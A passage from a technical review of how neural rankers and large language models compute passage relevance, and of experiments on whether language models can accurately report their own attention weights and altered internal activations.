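A correlation of 0.82 means the formula accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the cross-encoder's scores. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from feed-forward layers they did not analyse, from effects that a linear formula can't express, or from the model's general knowledge. Although the formula's scores resembled the cross-encoder's, it ranked passages worse, with an average nDCG@10 of 0.45 against 0.51. BM25 did better than both on the same candidates, scoring 0.53.

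The formula could fit well even if the model didn't multiply rarity by matching, because the formula also includes each signal separately. The experiment in which the rarity numbers were edited gives more direct evidence for the multiplication.

The attention weights capture M in the formula, the attention mass, which measures how strongly each question word matches the passage. But in the matching heads, attention mass had a correlation of only 0.14 with word rarity. Suppose one passage matches only "bridge" and another matches only "old", each with an attention mass of 0.6. With the invented IDF values above, the first match is worth 1.8 and the second 1.2. That difference comes from the embeddings and the heads in layer 10, not from the question's attention to the passage.

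### Other small rankers

*How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) tests how general this account is. It studies the same MiniLM model and two larger cross-encoders, MonoBERT-base with 12 layers and MonoBERT-large with 24, on ten datasets. Because patching takes a lot of compute at this scale, the paper uses gradients to estimate how much each head contributes to telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Eight of the ten most important heads in MiniLM were among Lu and colleagues' matching heads, which is strong agreement for two quite different methods.

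In all three models, attention heads that match identical words are in earlier layers than heads that match different words with related meanings. Information about relevance then gathers in the question's tokens before it reaches the classification token. When the researchers blocked all attention from the classification token in the early and middle layers, the rankings changed little, especially in the two smaller models.

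The models differ in how they finish the computation. MiniLM seems to refine the signals in the question and passage tokens before sending them to the classification token. MonoBERT-large sends less refined signals there and needs several more layers, including their feed-forward parts, to turn them into a relevance judgement. MonoBERT-base does some of both. Models with similar ranking quality can therefore differ in the steps that attention weights don't show.

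Vast and colleagues also found MiniLM heads that attend more strongly between question and passage when the passage is irrelevant. A read-out that adds up all heads would treat this attention as evidence of relevance. Vast and colleagues suggest that MiniLM may detect signs of irrelevance and score a passage as relevant when there are none. In one test, they removed all attention except the classification token's attention to itself. As they raised this weight from 0 to 1, MiniLM's confidence that an unrelated passage was relevant increased. This test used only one question and one passage, but the unusual heads behaved the same way across datasets.

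In another test, MiniLM kept about 80% of its ranking performance even though its classification token could attend only to itself. The researchers set the other weights to zero after the softmax, so the remaining weight still depended on how strongly the classification token had matched the other tokens. A single attention weight can therefore carry information about tokens other than the one it applies to.

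The matching heads also respond to shared words that don't make a passage relevant. Their attention differed less between relevant and irrelevant passages when BM25 had retrieved the irrelevant ones than when those were random. In MonoBERT-large, the two heads that stood out most with random passages no longer did with BM25 passages. High attention from a matching head is good evidence of a match, but weaker evidence that the passage answers the question.

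In *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, Van Marken and Petcu (2025) show that patching results can depend on how researchers build the test passages. They repeated Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff's 2024 study of TAS-B, a six-layer model that encodes the question and the passage separately and then compares the results. They found three heads that carry information about an extra question word in the passage, while the original study had found four. Patching these heads raised the score when the extra word was at the end of the passage and lowered it when the word was at the start. The heads had little effect on the lowest-ranked passages.

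### Large language models that judge relevance

Liu and colleagues looked for similar steps in Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model not trained specifically to rank. They used 100 questions, each with a relevant passage and an irrelevant one that BM25 had retrieved. In one prompt, they asked the model whether a passage answered the question, and in another, whether the first of two passages was more relevant than the second.

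Patching showed a sequence like the one in cross-encoders. Early layers had the most effect at the passage's tokens, middle layers at the instruction's tokens, and layers from 15 onwards at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The strongest early effect, 0.64 in layer 0 for the two-passage prompt, came from a feed-forward component, whose computation attention weights do not measure.

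Only two heads stood out at the last token, L15H4 (head 4 in layer 15) and L31H1. When Liu and colleagues converted the output of L31H1 directly into scores for the next token, "yes" or "no" consistently scored highest, so this head probably helps write the answer. The output of L15H4 didn't correspond to any clear word. They suspect it carries a signal that later layers turn into "yes" or "no". Neither result shows which part of the passage was relevant.

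The heads in which the question attends to the passage, such as L8H11, L10H1 and L10H2, had effects of at most about 0.1. They are in the same range of layers as the heads that CoRe selects for ranking in this model. A head can therefore be useful for reading out a ranking even if it has little effect on the model's judgement by itself. Part of the effect comes from where these heads attend, because patching only their attention scores gave results that correlated with those from patching their whole outputs (0.65 for one passage and 0.82 for two).

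Liu and colleagues then chose the 20 heads with the largest effects at each kind of position and simultaneously replaced their outputs with average values. The table gives F1 for the yes-or-no judgements, where 0.5 is chance level, and nDCG@10 for re-ranking with the one-passage prompt.

| Heads replaced | F1, one passage | F1, two passages | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
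| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 at the passage | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 at the question | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Top 20 at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Top 20 at the last token | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| All four sets together | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Replacing fewer than a tenth of the model's 1,024 heads removed its ability to judge relevance and left its re-ranking no better than the original search order, which scored 0.51. Most of this loss came from replacing heads at the last token. If those heads control the choice between "yes" and "no", replacing them might ruin any yes-or-no task, so the result doesn't show that they compute relevance. Replacing the top heads at the passage had almost no effect, perhaps because other components hold the same information.

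Patching also finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used the same Llama model and kept the question and passage fixed. It changed only whether the prompt described the model as a good search assistant ("talented", "reliable") or a bad one ("faulty", "confused"). The largest effects at the last token now came from L14H24 (0.12) and L13H23 (0.09), not L15H4 and L31H1.

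These descriptions can affect rankings a lot. On one dataset, nDCG@10 ranged from 0.09 to 0.56 depending on which negative words the prompt used. Patching the vectors at the question's or passage's tokens restored almost none of the difference. The information instead passed from the description to the instruction and then to the last token. A ranking based on attention from the question to the passages would probably miss much of this effect.

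### What changes when a language model learns to rank

Comparing a model before and after it learns to rank is another way to find the parts that compute relevance. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) does this with RankLLaMA, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that outputs a relevance score. RankLLaMA's developers fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's matrices. Fine-tuning raised nDCG, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.20 to 0.91 on a test with one relevant and 99 random passages per question.

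The researchers then undid the changes to attention in some layers but kept all the changes to the feed-forward parts. Undoing the attention changes in layers 13 to 18 lowered nDCG the most. Keeping them only in a group of six layers between 10 and 18 still gave a gain of over 0.4 over the original model. Some of that gain must be due to the feed-forward changes, so we can't tell how much came from attention.

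Perlman and colleagues next measured how fine-tuning changed the attention weights, leaving out attention to the sink. Attention to rare words increased in layers 8 to 19, and attention from the passage to the question, which comes first in this model's input, increased in layers 8 to 22. Attention between identical words mostly decreased.

Attention to rare words increased the most in the groups of layers where the attention changes helped ranking the most, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.71 for attention from passage to question and only 0.37 for attention between identical words. But the last measure includes tokens attending to themselves, and the correlation was 0.92 when the researchers counted only passage words attending to the same words in the question.

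So rarity can affect attention weights directly in a language model, at least after fine-tuning. But these correlations don't show that the new attention patterns caused the better rankings. The groups of layers overlap, which makes the correlations less reliable than they look. The researchers also measured attention only for relevant passages, so we don't know whether these patterns distinguish them from irrelevant ones.

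### From small rankers to large models

Language models seem to follow roughly the same order of steps as small rankers. The early and middle layers combine information from the question and passage, and the output position uses it later. Liu and colleagues found a similar progression in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Three kinds of evidence from Llama models also suggest that the middle layers matter: the heads that rank passages best, the patching results, and the changes during fine-tuning.

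There is much less evidence that large models use anything like the BM25 formula. Lu and colleagues tested it only in MiniLM. Vast and colleagues cite a study by Chowdhury and colleagues that looked for ranking signals inside fine-tuned language models. It found information about how many of the question's words a passage contains, but no linear trace of BM25 scores. A model could still combine word matching and word rarity in some other way, and no one has traced the full computation in a large model as Lu and colleagues did in MiniLM.

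The language models in these studies have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each judged one or two passages at a time. A model answering a question from a page of text has a different task. It can use a sentence without giving it a relevance score, so we can't tell from these studies whether it ranks the sentences.

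## What a model could know about its own attention

Asking a model how it divided its attention is easier than tracing a ranking through its circuits, which takes open weights and a lot of work, but the answer can be wrong. Suppose a model is given the bridge prompt and its answer puts its attention at 0.05 for S1, 0.50 for S2, 0.40 for S3 and 0.05 for S4. The invented head's actual attention masses, rescaled to sum to 1 over the four sentences, are 0.37 for S1, 0.31 for S2, 0.20 for S3 and 0.11 for S4. The answer is sensible as a judgement of relevance but wrong about attention, because S1 received the most.

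### What counts as an accurate self-report

A self-report of attention is accurate if it meets three conditions. The reported numbers must match the measured weights, they must change when an experimenter changes the weights, and they must be closer to the weights than the guess of someone who has only read the same text. With r for the reported share of each sentence and m for the measured one, a simple measure of the mismatch is

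$$d(r, m) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s |r_s - m_s|$$

The measure is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, and the report above scores 0.39. The comparison must also specify which attention head and position it uses.

A match between a model's description of its attention and the measured weights is, on its own, weak evidence that the description is based on those weights. The answer that the start token gets the largest share of attention would usually be right, because attention sinks are so common, and a model could have learned this from papers about transformers.

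Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for introspection in general:

- **Accuracy:** the description of the internal state is correct.
- **Grounding:** the description would change if the state changed.
- **Internality:** the model didn't work out its state by reading what it had already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model internally registers that it is in this state, before or while it describes it.

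Lindsey explains the last criterion with the example of a model that an experimenter pushes towards the word "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model replies "I am thinking about love." The sentence is true, but the model may have begun it as an ordinary answer, without having detected anything about its own state before it reached the word "love".

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) require two things for a model's report to count as introspection. Privileged access means that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone doesn't reveal. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation of another representation, as in "my answer was a guess".

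If a model names S2 before writing anything else, its report meets the internality criterion because the model can't have inferred the answer from its own output. The report still fails the privileged access criterion, since anyone could have guessed S2 from the prompt. A guess would also fail Lindsey's grounding criterion if someone altered the attention and the report stayed the same.

The main disagreement is about what a model's answers can show. Lindsey argues that a model must have registered an unusual thought to say "yes" when asked whether it notices one, but did not demonstrate metacognitive representations directly. Singh and colleagues reply that a simpler mechanism could give the same answer. If an alteration makes one of the model's vectors longer, a feature that detects long vectors could directly raise the probability of "my activations were altered". They would test for this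 with unaltered long vectors and with altered vectors that are not long. They would also check whether the model uses the signal for anything else, such as hedging its answers.

This dispute doesn't matter to someone who only wants a correct list of attention weights. Singh and colleagues compare their simple mechanism to a bimetallic strip, which bends with temperature without necessarily representing it. A thermometer made from such a strip still works, so second-order computation is not one of the three conditions above.

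### The argument from architecture

A short argument suggests that a transformer can't look up its past attention:

1. A head passes on only the weighted sum of the value vectors.
2. The layer then discards the weights. The software caches key and value vectors for later tokens, but not weights.
3. When the model later answers "What did you attend to?", it can use only what the heads passed on or what the cache holds.
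4. It must therefore infer the weights or compute something like them again.

This is mostly right, but it doesn't show that accurate self-reports are impossible.

### What a head's output reveals

The weighted sum can reveal the weights if the value vectors are different enough. In the example, S2 has a mass of 0.11 and S3 has 0.07. If every token in S2 has the value vector (1, 0), every token in S3 has (0, 1), and all other value vectors are zero, the output is (0.11, 0.07), which contains both masses. If the tokens in both sentences instead have (1, 0), because both sentences supply the year, the output is (0.18, 0) and the split is lost. Attention is therefore hardest to recover when two sentences supply the same information, which is often when people want to know which one the model used.

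Because of the limit Brunner and colleagues proved, even someone who knew all the value vectors could work out every token's weight only in a short text. The weights are harder to recover from the next layer's input, which contains only the combined output of all the heads, added to the results of earlier layers.

### What the cache keeps

A token's key and value vectors never change, so the software stores them and adds one new pair per layer at each step. Real Python's *key-value cache (KV cache)* notes that the cache doesn't store query vectors, because each step needs only the current token's. Training code often discards the attention weights too. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) describes how the software recomputes them from the query and key vectors when it needs them again.

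Merely storing the weights wouldn't help the model, because no part of an ordinary transformer takes them as input. If an operator pasted them into the prompt, the model could repeat them correctly, but so could any other model given the same prompt.

The third premise holds for ordinary transformers. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that the vectors at a new position depend only on the new token and the cache.

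The cache has room for some record of attention. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) defines a transformer's state as all its stored key and value vectors. In Llama 3 8B, these hold 65,536 numbers per token. The last token of the bridge prompt has 51,200 attention weights, while the last token of a 1,000-token prompt would have about a million. So at least for short prompts, the weights would fit in the cache, and they are missing because nothing writes them there.

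A head's layer also matters because, as *information flow in transformers* points out, only some of a transformer's later operations can access a value it has computed. The output of a head in layer 10 affects the cached vectors from layer 11 onwards, so at later positions only those layers can use it. A head in the last layer doesn't affect the cache. Its output influences only the choice of the next token, and any reader of the text can see that token.

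### Repeating the search

A later token can compute new weights over the same cached key vectors. If the request for a report produces a query vector similar to the original, the head will attend to much the same sentences, but a small difference between the two query vectors can change their order. Suppose one token in each sentence receives all of that sentence's attention mass. Before the softmax, S2's token then scores only 0.45 higher than S3's, since ln(0.11/0.07) ≈ 0.45. A new query vector that shifts this difference by 0.5 in S3's favour would put S3 ahead of S2.

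The model also can't report the new weights any more easily than the old ones, because the head passes on only a weighted sum. The head can copy content from the sentence with the highest weight, which may be enough for the model to name that sentence. The model would need some further mechanism to write "0.11" and "0.07".

Singh and colleagues discuss a similar strategy, in which a model predicts its own behaviour by internally working out what it would answer. They accept that this gives privileged access, but it doesn't require second-order computation. Attention raises a further problem, because a repeated search shows where the model attends now and could miss a change that an experimenter made to the original search.

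Models may still be able to check some of their earlier computations. Lindsey suggests that some Claude models judge whether they meant to write a word by comparing it with cached results from before the word appeared. An attention head could make this comparison if its query vector represented the word and a key vector cached earlier represented the model's intention.

### Training a signal

Training could in principle create a signal that carries the weights. Suppose one head's value vectors reserve four entries as tags. Every token in S1 has a 1 in the first of these entries and zeros in the others, every token in S2 has a 1 in the second, and so on. The weighted sum then contains the exact attention masses, 0.13, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.04, which later layers could copy into the cache. This would use 4 of the 128 entries in a Llama 3 8B value vector. The architecture therefore allows an accurate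 self-report for at least a few heads and sentences.

It is less clear why ordinary training would produce such tags. Next-token prediction rewards a model for using the information in S2, not for recording how much attention S2 received. One possible reason comes from attention schema theory in neuroscience, which proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and that this model helps it control attention and predict what other people will do. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) tests parts of this theory in transformers, and *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) builds an attention schema into one. But a simplified model might be good enough for control without giving accurate values for individual heads.

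Fine-tuning can make some self-reports more accurate. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to make certain decisions could also learn to report the preferences behind them, without any training on reports. Information about the preferences moved to earlier layers, perhaps because the model's existing reporting mechanisms could reach it there. The attention weights of a head in layer 20 can't move to an earlier layer, though training could make an earlier head do the same search.

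To report on its attention, a model must also be able to use the stored information when it produces words. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found two groups of heads involved in reporting where an experimenter had altered a model. One group affects which position the model names, and the other affects whether it names one at all. A model could therefore hold the right information and still not report it.

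### Two thought experiments

Suppose a model reads the bridge prompt twice, and the second time an experimenter alters one head at the last token of the question so that S4's attention mass rises from 0.04 to 0.30. The text is the same, so a report based on the text won't change. A report based on a repeated search may not change either, because the key vectors in that layer are the same. A report will reflect the change only if it depends on what the altered head passed on.

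If the experimenter instead switches to a different set of weights that gives the head the same output, everything the model computes afterwards stays the same, including its report. The report therefore can't be right about both sets of weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues' objection applies here too, since the head might never produce the second set by itself. In that case the report could still be right whenever nobody interferes.

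The second thought experiment compares the altered model with an unaltered copy that reads the same text. The copy gets the same request, reworded to ask about the altered model's attention. If the two do equally well, the altered model has shown no privileged access to its own attention.

The comparison works only if someone has altered the original. Otherwise, the copy processes the same text with the same parameters, so it computes the same attention weights. Even if the original and the copy could both report their weights perfectly, they would give the same answer. For unaltered runs, the text-only reader has to be a different model or a classifier trained on the text.

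### A decisive test

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered parts of open-weight models and asked the models whether anything had changed. Ferrara did not ask about attention weights, but most of the study's controls would suit a test with questions about them.

The researchers would first choose the heads. One candidate is L10H1 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 21 layers above it and in which the question attends to the passage. A model can't be expected to know what "L10H1" means, so it needs example texts with the attention masses measured for that head. A first version of the test, with examples only from unaltered runs, would show what the model can already report, but the model may learn to guess attention from the text. A second version should therefore include altered runs among the examples and test the model on new texts, to show what it can learn to report.

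In each trial, the researchers record L10H1's weights at the last token of the question. They then pick a sentence at random and add a constant to the scores of its tokens before the softmax. In the bridge example, adding 2.33 to the scores for S4 has this effect:

| Part of the prompt | Mass before | Mass after |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.50 | 0.365 |
| S1 (council meeting) | 0.13 | 0.095 |
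| S2 (closed in 1987 after a flood) | 0.11 | 0.080 |
| S3 (closure cut off the mill) | 0.07 | 0.051 |
| S4 (new bridge nearby) | 0.04 | 0.300 |
| The question | 0.15 | 0.109 |

Nothing in the text shows that S4 now ranks first among the sentences. If the model repeated the report from the start of this section, the mismatch would rise from 0.39 to 0.65. The model passes only if its reports on altered trials have a smaller average mismatch than those of the best text-only reader. Ferrara proposes three such readers: an unaltered copy of the model, a stronger model and a trained classifier.

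The request for a report must come after the text. If it came first, it would change the vectors at every later position, and so the attention the model is supposed to report. A request after the text can't affect the weights already computed, because later tokens never change the representation of an earlier one, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* confirms. But the request's own tokens have new weights, and the model might report those instead.

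The alteration must also end before the request begins. Otherwise it could change how the model processes the request, so that the model in effect answers a different one. Ferrara calls this "probe-encoding perturbation".

Several controls deal with other ways to get the right answer:

- In sham trials, the researchers alter nothing, and the report should stay the same.
- In other trials, they alter a different head in layer 10. This leaves L10H1's weights at that position unchanged, so the report on L10H1 should not change either. The two alterations should have equal effects on the model's next-token probabilities, since Ferrara points out that alterations of equal size can do unequal damage.
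- In half of the trials, they ask which sentence received the least attention. Extra attention to S4 might make the model more likely to mention S4 whatever the request, and this would then produce wrong answers.
- They also alter a head in the last layer at the same position. The request follows in the same prompt, so this can't affect the report. If the report seems to follow the change, there is a mistake in the experiment.

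A failure would be informative only if the test could have detected a success. Ferrara checks this with a model trained to report the alterations. A model with tags in its value vectors could serve the same purpose here. Ferrara also uses an equivalence test to calculate the largest ability consistent with the data, rather than only reporting that none was found.

The researchers should also train a simple classifier to identify the boosted sentence from the cached vectors. If the classifier succeeds where the model fails, the cache contains the information but the model doesn't report it. If both fail, the information may never have reached the cache or may be there in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

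## Experiments on whether models can report their own processing

No study seems to have compared a model's reported attention weights with its measured ones. In some demonstrations, people prompt a chat model for an "attention map", which lists words and the importance of each, but don't check the map against the model's attention. Such a map shows at most which words the model describes as important, much as a written ranking shows which passages it describes as relevant.

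In the closest experiments, a model reports something else about its own processing and researchers check the report. Models have reported which sentences an answer depended on, how they weigh different features when making a choice, and whether and where someone altered their activations (the vectors they compute). Some of these reports are accurate, mostly after special training or under conditions that researchers chose to make the task easier.

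### Reports of which sentences mattered

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B write short biographies from lists of facts, with one fact per sentence. Each model then rated how important every fact was to one chosen sentence of its own biography.

To check the ratings, the researchers ran the model twice more, once with only the facts it had rated as important and once with only the others. They measured how much of the chosen sentence survived in each new text, and subtracted:

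$$\text{gap} = F(\text{text from the important facts}) - F(\text{text from the other facts})$$

F measures survival, and a positive gap means that the important facts preserved the sentence better. The researchers used three versions of F: whether the new text implies the sentence, how similar in meaning the closest sentence in the new text is, and how probable the original sentence is given the reduced list. The table also shows the gaps when other raters chose the facts.

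| Who rated the facts | Llama's text: implied | Similar | Probable | Gemma's text: implied | Similar | Probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the text | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 | 0.289 | −0.065 | 0.014 |
| The other of these two models | 0.083 | −0.015 | −0.056 | 0.143 | −0.074 | −0.077 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.240 | 0.037 | 0.225 |
| A word-matching program | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.725 |
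| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 | −0.283 | −0.152 | −0.130 |

Both models' ratings of their own text had negative gaps on similarity, and Llama's were barely better than random. Both gaps were positive on implication, which the researchers treat as their main measure. Gemma scored 0.289, higher than the 0.228 for the attribution tool Rezaee and colleagues built, although they state that the tool does better than the models' self-explanations.

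A negative gap doesn't always mean that a rating is wrong. Random choices get strongly negative gaps partly because they select only a few facts and leave most of the useful ones in the other list, and the same can happen when a model names too few facts. Redundancy also affects the gap. In the bridge example, a correct report that the year came from S2 would have a gap near zero, because S3 still supplies the year.

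Gemma and Gemini both rated the facts behind Llama's text better than Llama did on all three measures. Gemini also rated the facts behind Gemma's text better than Gemma did on two of the three. Being good at judging which facts support a sentence seems to matter more than having written the text. Gemma's score on implication is the only result that might suggest a model has privileged access to its own processing.

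The study also allows an indirect comparison between ratings and attention. Rezaee and colleagues averaged the last layer's attention over its heads and added it up for each fact. The fact with the most attention was among the word-matching program's top choices 90.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the fact that Llama rated highest. The results for the researchers' own tool are identical in both comparisons, so the two comparisons probably cover the same texts. If they do, the fact with the most attention differed from the highest-rated fact at least 58% of the time.

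This is a good reason not to use a model's importance ratings in place of its attention weights. It doesn't test whether Llama can report its attention, though, because the prompt asked about importance and using the last layer is only one of many possible ways to measure attention.

### Reports of learned preferences

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report numbers that training has instilled in them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeats their task with open-weight Qwen3 models. The researchers invent 100 characters, each choosing between products of one kind. Gregor Samsa, for instance, chooses washing machines, and has hidden preferences about noise, price and three other attributes. The value of a product x to him is

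$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

where p is the strength of each preference and the fraction puts each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers draw the preferences at random, so common sense can't predict them. They fine-tune a model on the characters' choices but never show it the numbers.

The researchers then estimate the model's preferences from its choices and, in a separate conversation, ask the model to report those preferences as numbers. The reports count as faithful if they correlate with the estimates, even if the model learned preferences other than the intended ones. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model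 had received no training on reports.

Smaller models also learned to choose well but didn't learn to report the new preferences. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions ended up negatively correlated with their choices. The researchers improved the 14-billion-parameter model's reports by training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, which forced it to store the preferences in those early layers.

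They also estimated which layers mattered for choosing and for reporting in 64 further versions of the 32-billion-parameter model. In the versions with faithful reports, layer 38 mattered most for both. In the others, layer 38 mattered most for reporting and layer 49 for choosing. This suggests that faithful reports draw on the same stored information as the choices, rather than matching them by chance.

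Attention weights are harder to report than preferences of this kind because they change with every prompt, while training stores a preference in the model's parameters. Singh and colleagues point out that Plunkett and colleagues themselves say the reports may reflect stored knowledge instead of real-time monitoring. A model might be able to report that it generally prefers quiet washing machines but not which sentence it used a moment ago.

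Researchers can also train models directly to explain their own computations, as in work by Li and others cited by Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026) in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*. Such training could help models explain their attention, but their explanations would still have to be better than those of a reader who has only the text.

### Comparisons with an outside reader

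Several studies make this comparison for other internal quantities. *Looking Inward* proposes that a model with privileged access should predict its own behaviour better than a second model can, even one trained on examples of that behaviour. According to Singh and colleagues, models passed this test only after fine-tuning, and they may have done so by internally working out what they would do.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) examines the probabilities that a model assigns to pieces of text, which more closely resemble attention weights. The researchers asked a model questions in words and checked whether its answers matched its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. They found no compelling evidence that they did. The more alike two models were, the more strongly one model's answers were related to the other's probabilities, as with two models that differed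 only in their random starting point. A reported attention ranking could likewise match the measured one because similar models attend to similar sentences.

Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues in which a model had to predict labels computed from its own activations. The model read short descriptions of everyday behaviour, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried." For each sentence, the researchers projected the model's internal vector onto a chosen direction and assigned one of two labels based on the result. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Ji-An and colleagues took success as evidence that models can monitor their activations.

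Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input vectors alone, before any layer had processed them. It predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. They also made labels from a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The model could still have predicted these labels if it had access to its activations, but its accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

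The same problem appeared in a study where models had to predict how strongly they favoured a fact learned in training over a false claim in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B chose the correct level out of three 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time.

### Noticing an altered activation

Privileged access is easier to test when an experimenter changes the model's activations but not the text, because the text then contains no clue to the change. Lindsey does this with concept injection. The experimenter records the model's vector for a prompt about one concept, subtracts the average vector for prompts about other words, and adds the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. The experimenter also tells the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" and asks whether it notices one.

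Some Claude models noticed an injection in some trials and occasionally named the injected concept. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's production models never reported one, whereas a model that guessed "yes" would have raised many false alarms.

However, the injection could raise the probability of "yes" for reasons unrelated to the model noticing it. *Introspection or confusion?*, a forum post, describes a simplified version of the experiment on open-weight models with up to 22 billion parameters. The effect was easy to reproduce, but the author attributes it to noise from the added vector. Trials without an injection can't rule this out because they contain no such noise.

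Singh and colleagues tested a related explanation, that models can tell something is unusual but not that their activations have been changed. In one condition, they left the activations alone and put an odd instruction in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X." When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could answer only that there was an injection or that nothing had happened, both reproduced the pattern seen in Claude, but they also often classified the odd prompts as injections.

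The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama scored near chance and chose "injection" too often. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. This is good evidence that these models can't identify the source of a disturbance, though they might still detect one.

Ferrara found no sign of even this weaker ability. The study includes over 78,000 measurements on eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters. Its main result comes from 11,216 pairs of runs on two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each pair, one run had altered activations in layer 16 and the other did not. With g as the model's score for "something changed", the study measures

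$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_{\text{altered}} > g_{\text{unaltered}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(g_{\text{altered}} = g_{\text{unaltered}})$$

The models scored about 0.5007, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. That is less than one extra correct pair in a thousand. The equivalence test puts the advantage over guessing below 0.0015. The exact value means little, because the models often gave answers that Ferrara's software couldn't read. Counting those answers as "no change", instead of dropping the pairs, would put the models slightly below chance.

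The activations did contain the missing information. A linear classifier that read them in layer 16 identified altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. In later layers it made no errors on 48 test examples. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report changes to the first three tokens. The copy correctly classified all 100 unaltered runs and all 100 altered runs, whose changes it hadn't seen in training.

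The ordinary Qwen model answered "no change" in every readable trial, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. But it was less confident in that answer when Ferrara had altered the model, and its confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. Some of the information therefore affected what the model wrote but not its yes-or-no answer. A test of attention reports should therefore ask the model to give a number for each sentence as well as name the top one.

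### Locating an altered token or sentence

Asking where a change occurred avoids the bias towards "yes" and is closer to asking which sentence received the most attention. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, the prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers alter the vector at one of them or at none. With v for the concept vector, scaled to length 1, the change is

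$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert\, v$$

so a strength α of 1 adds a vector as long as the original. The model must answer with the label of the altered token or with "none". The researchers take the most probable of these answers for the first output token, so the model can't use its own earlier text as a clue.

Gemma-3-12B located 66% of the changes, Qwen3-4B 54% and Llama-3.1-8B 44%, averaged over six kinds of label. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. Accuracy depended heavily on the labels, and Gemma's was 84% with the digits 0 to 9 in order but 39% with number words in random order. When nothing had changed, Llama correctly answered "none" 63% of the time on average, but only 13% with shuffled digits.

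Two controls support the result. Putting the concept words into the text without any injection did not lead the models to name the right positions. Adding random vectors of the same length also left accuracy below chance, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the change. But the researchers first chose the layer and strength that worked best in each model, then kept the 300 concepts that the models located most accurately, so the averages don't apply to an arbitrary change.

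These reports depend on two groups of heads. In each model, 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affect whether the model names a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it names. To separate these roles, the researchers started from an unaltered run and copied in the gate heads' outputs from a run with one position altered and the router heads' outputs from a run with a different position altered. The models named the position altered in the router heads' run in 38 to 40% of trials and the position altered in the gate heads' run in 3 to 5%.

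The router heads attend from the last token of the prompt to the token just after the altered one. This attention affects which candidate the models choose. When the researchers forced it towards a different candidate, that candidate became the most common answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

The attention of the router heads produces this answer, just as a head that copies "1987" from S2 produces the year. The model hasn't measured that attention, so the answer is not a self-report of it, though it can look like an accurate one. The answer is also not evidence of how another head divided its attention while the model read the question.

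In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 models a list of nine short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly". They added the same vector to every word of one sentence and asked which one someone had altered "from the inside", taking the most probable digit as the answer. OLMo 3 is a model family with public weights from every stage of training.

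With a vector four times the typical length added at layer 0, the 32-billion-parameter model named the right sentence 89.6% of the time. With the same strength at layer 6, its accuracy fell to 37.7%, still above the 11.1% expected from guessing. A linear classifier that read the activations in layer 24 scored 99.1% when the vector was added at layer 0 and 83.1% when it was added at layer 6.

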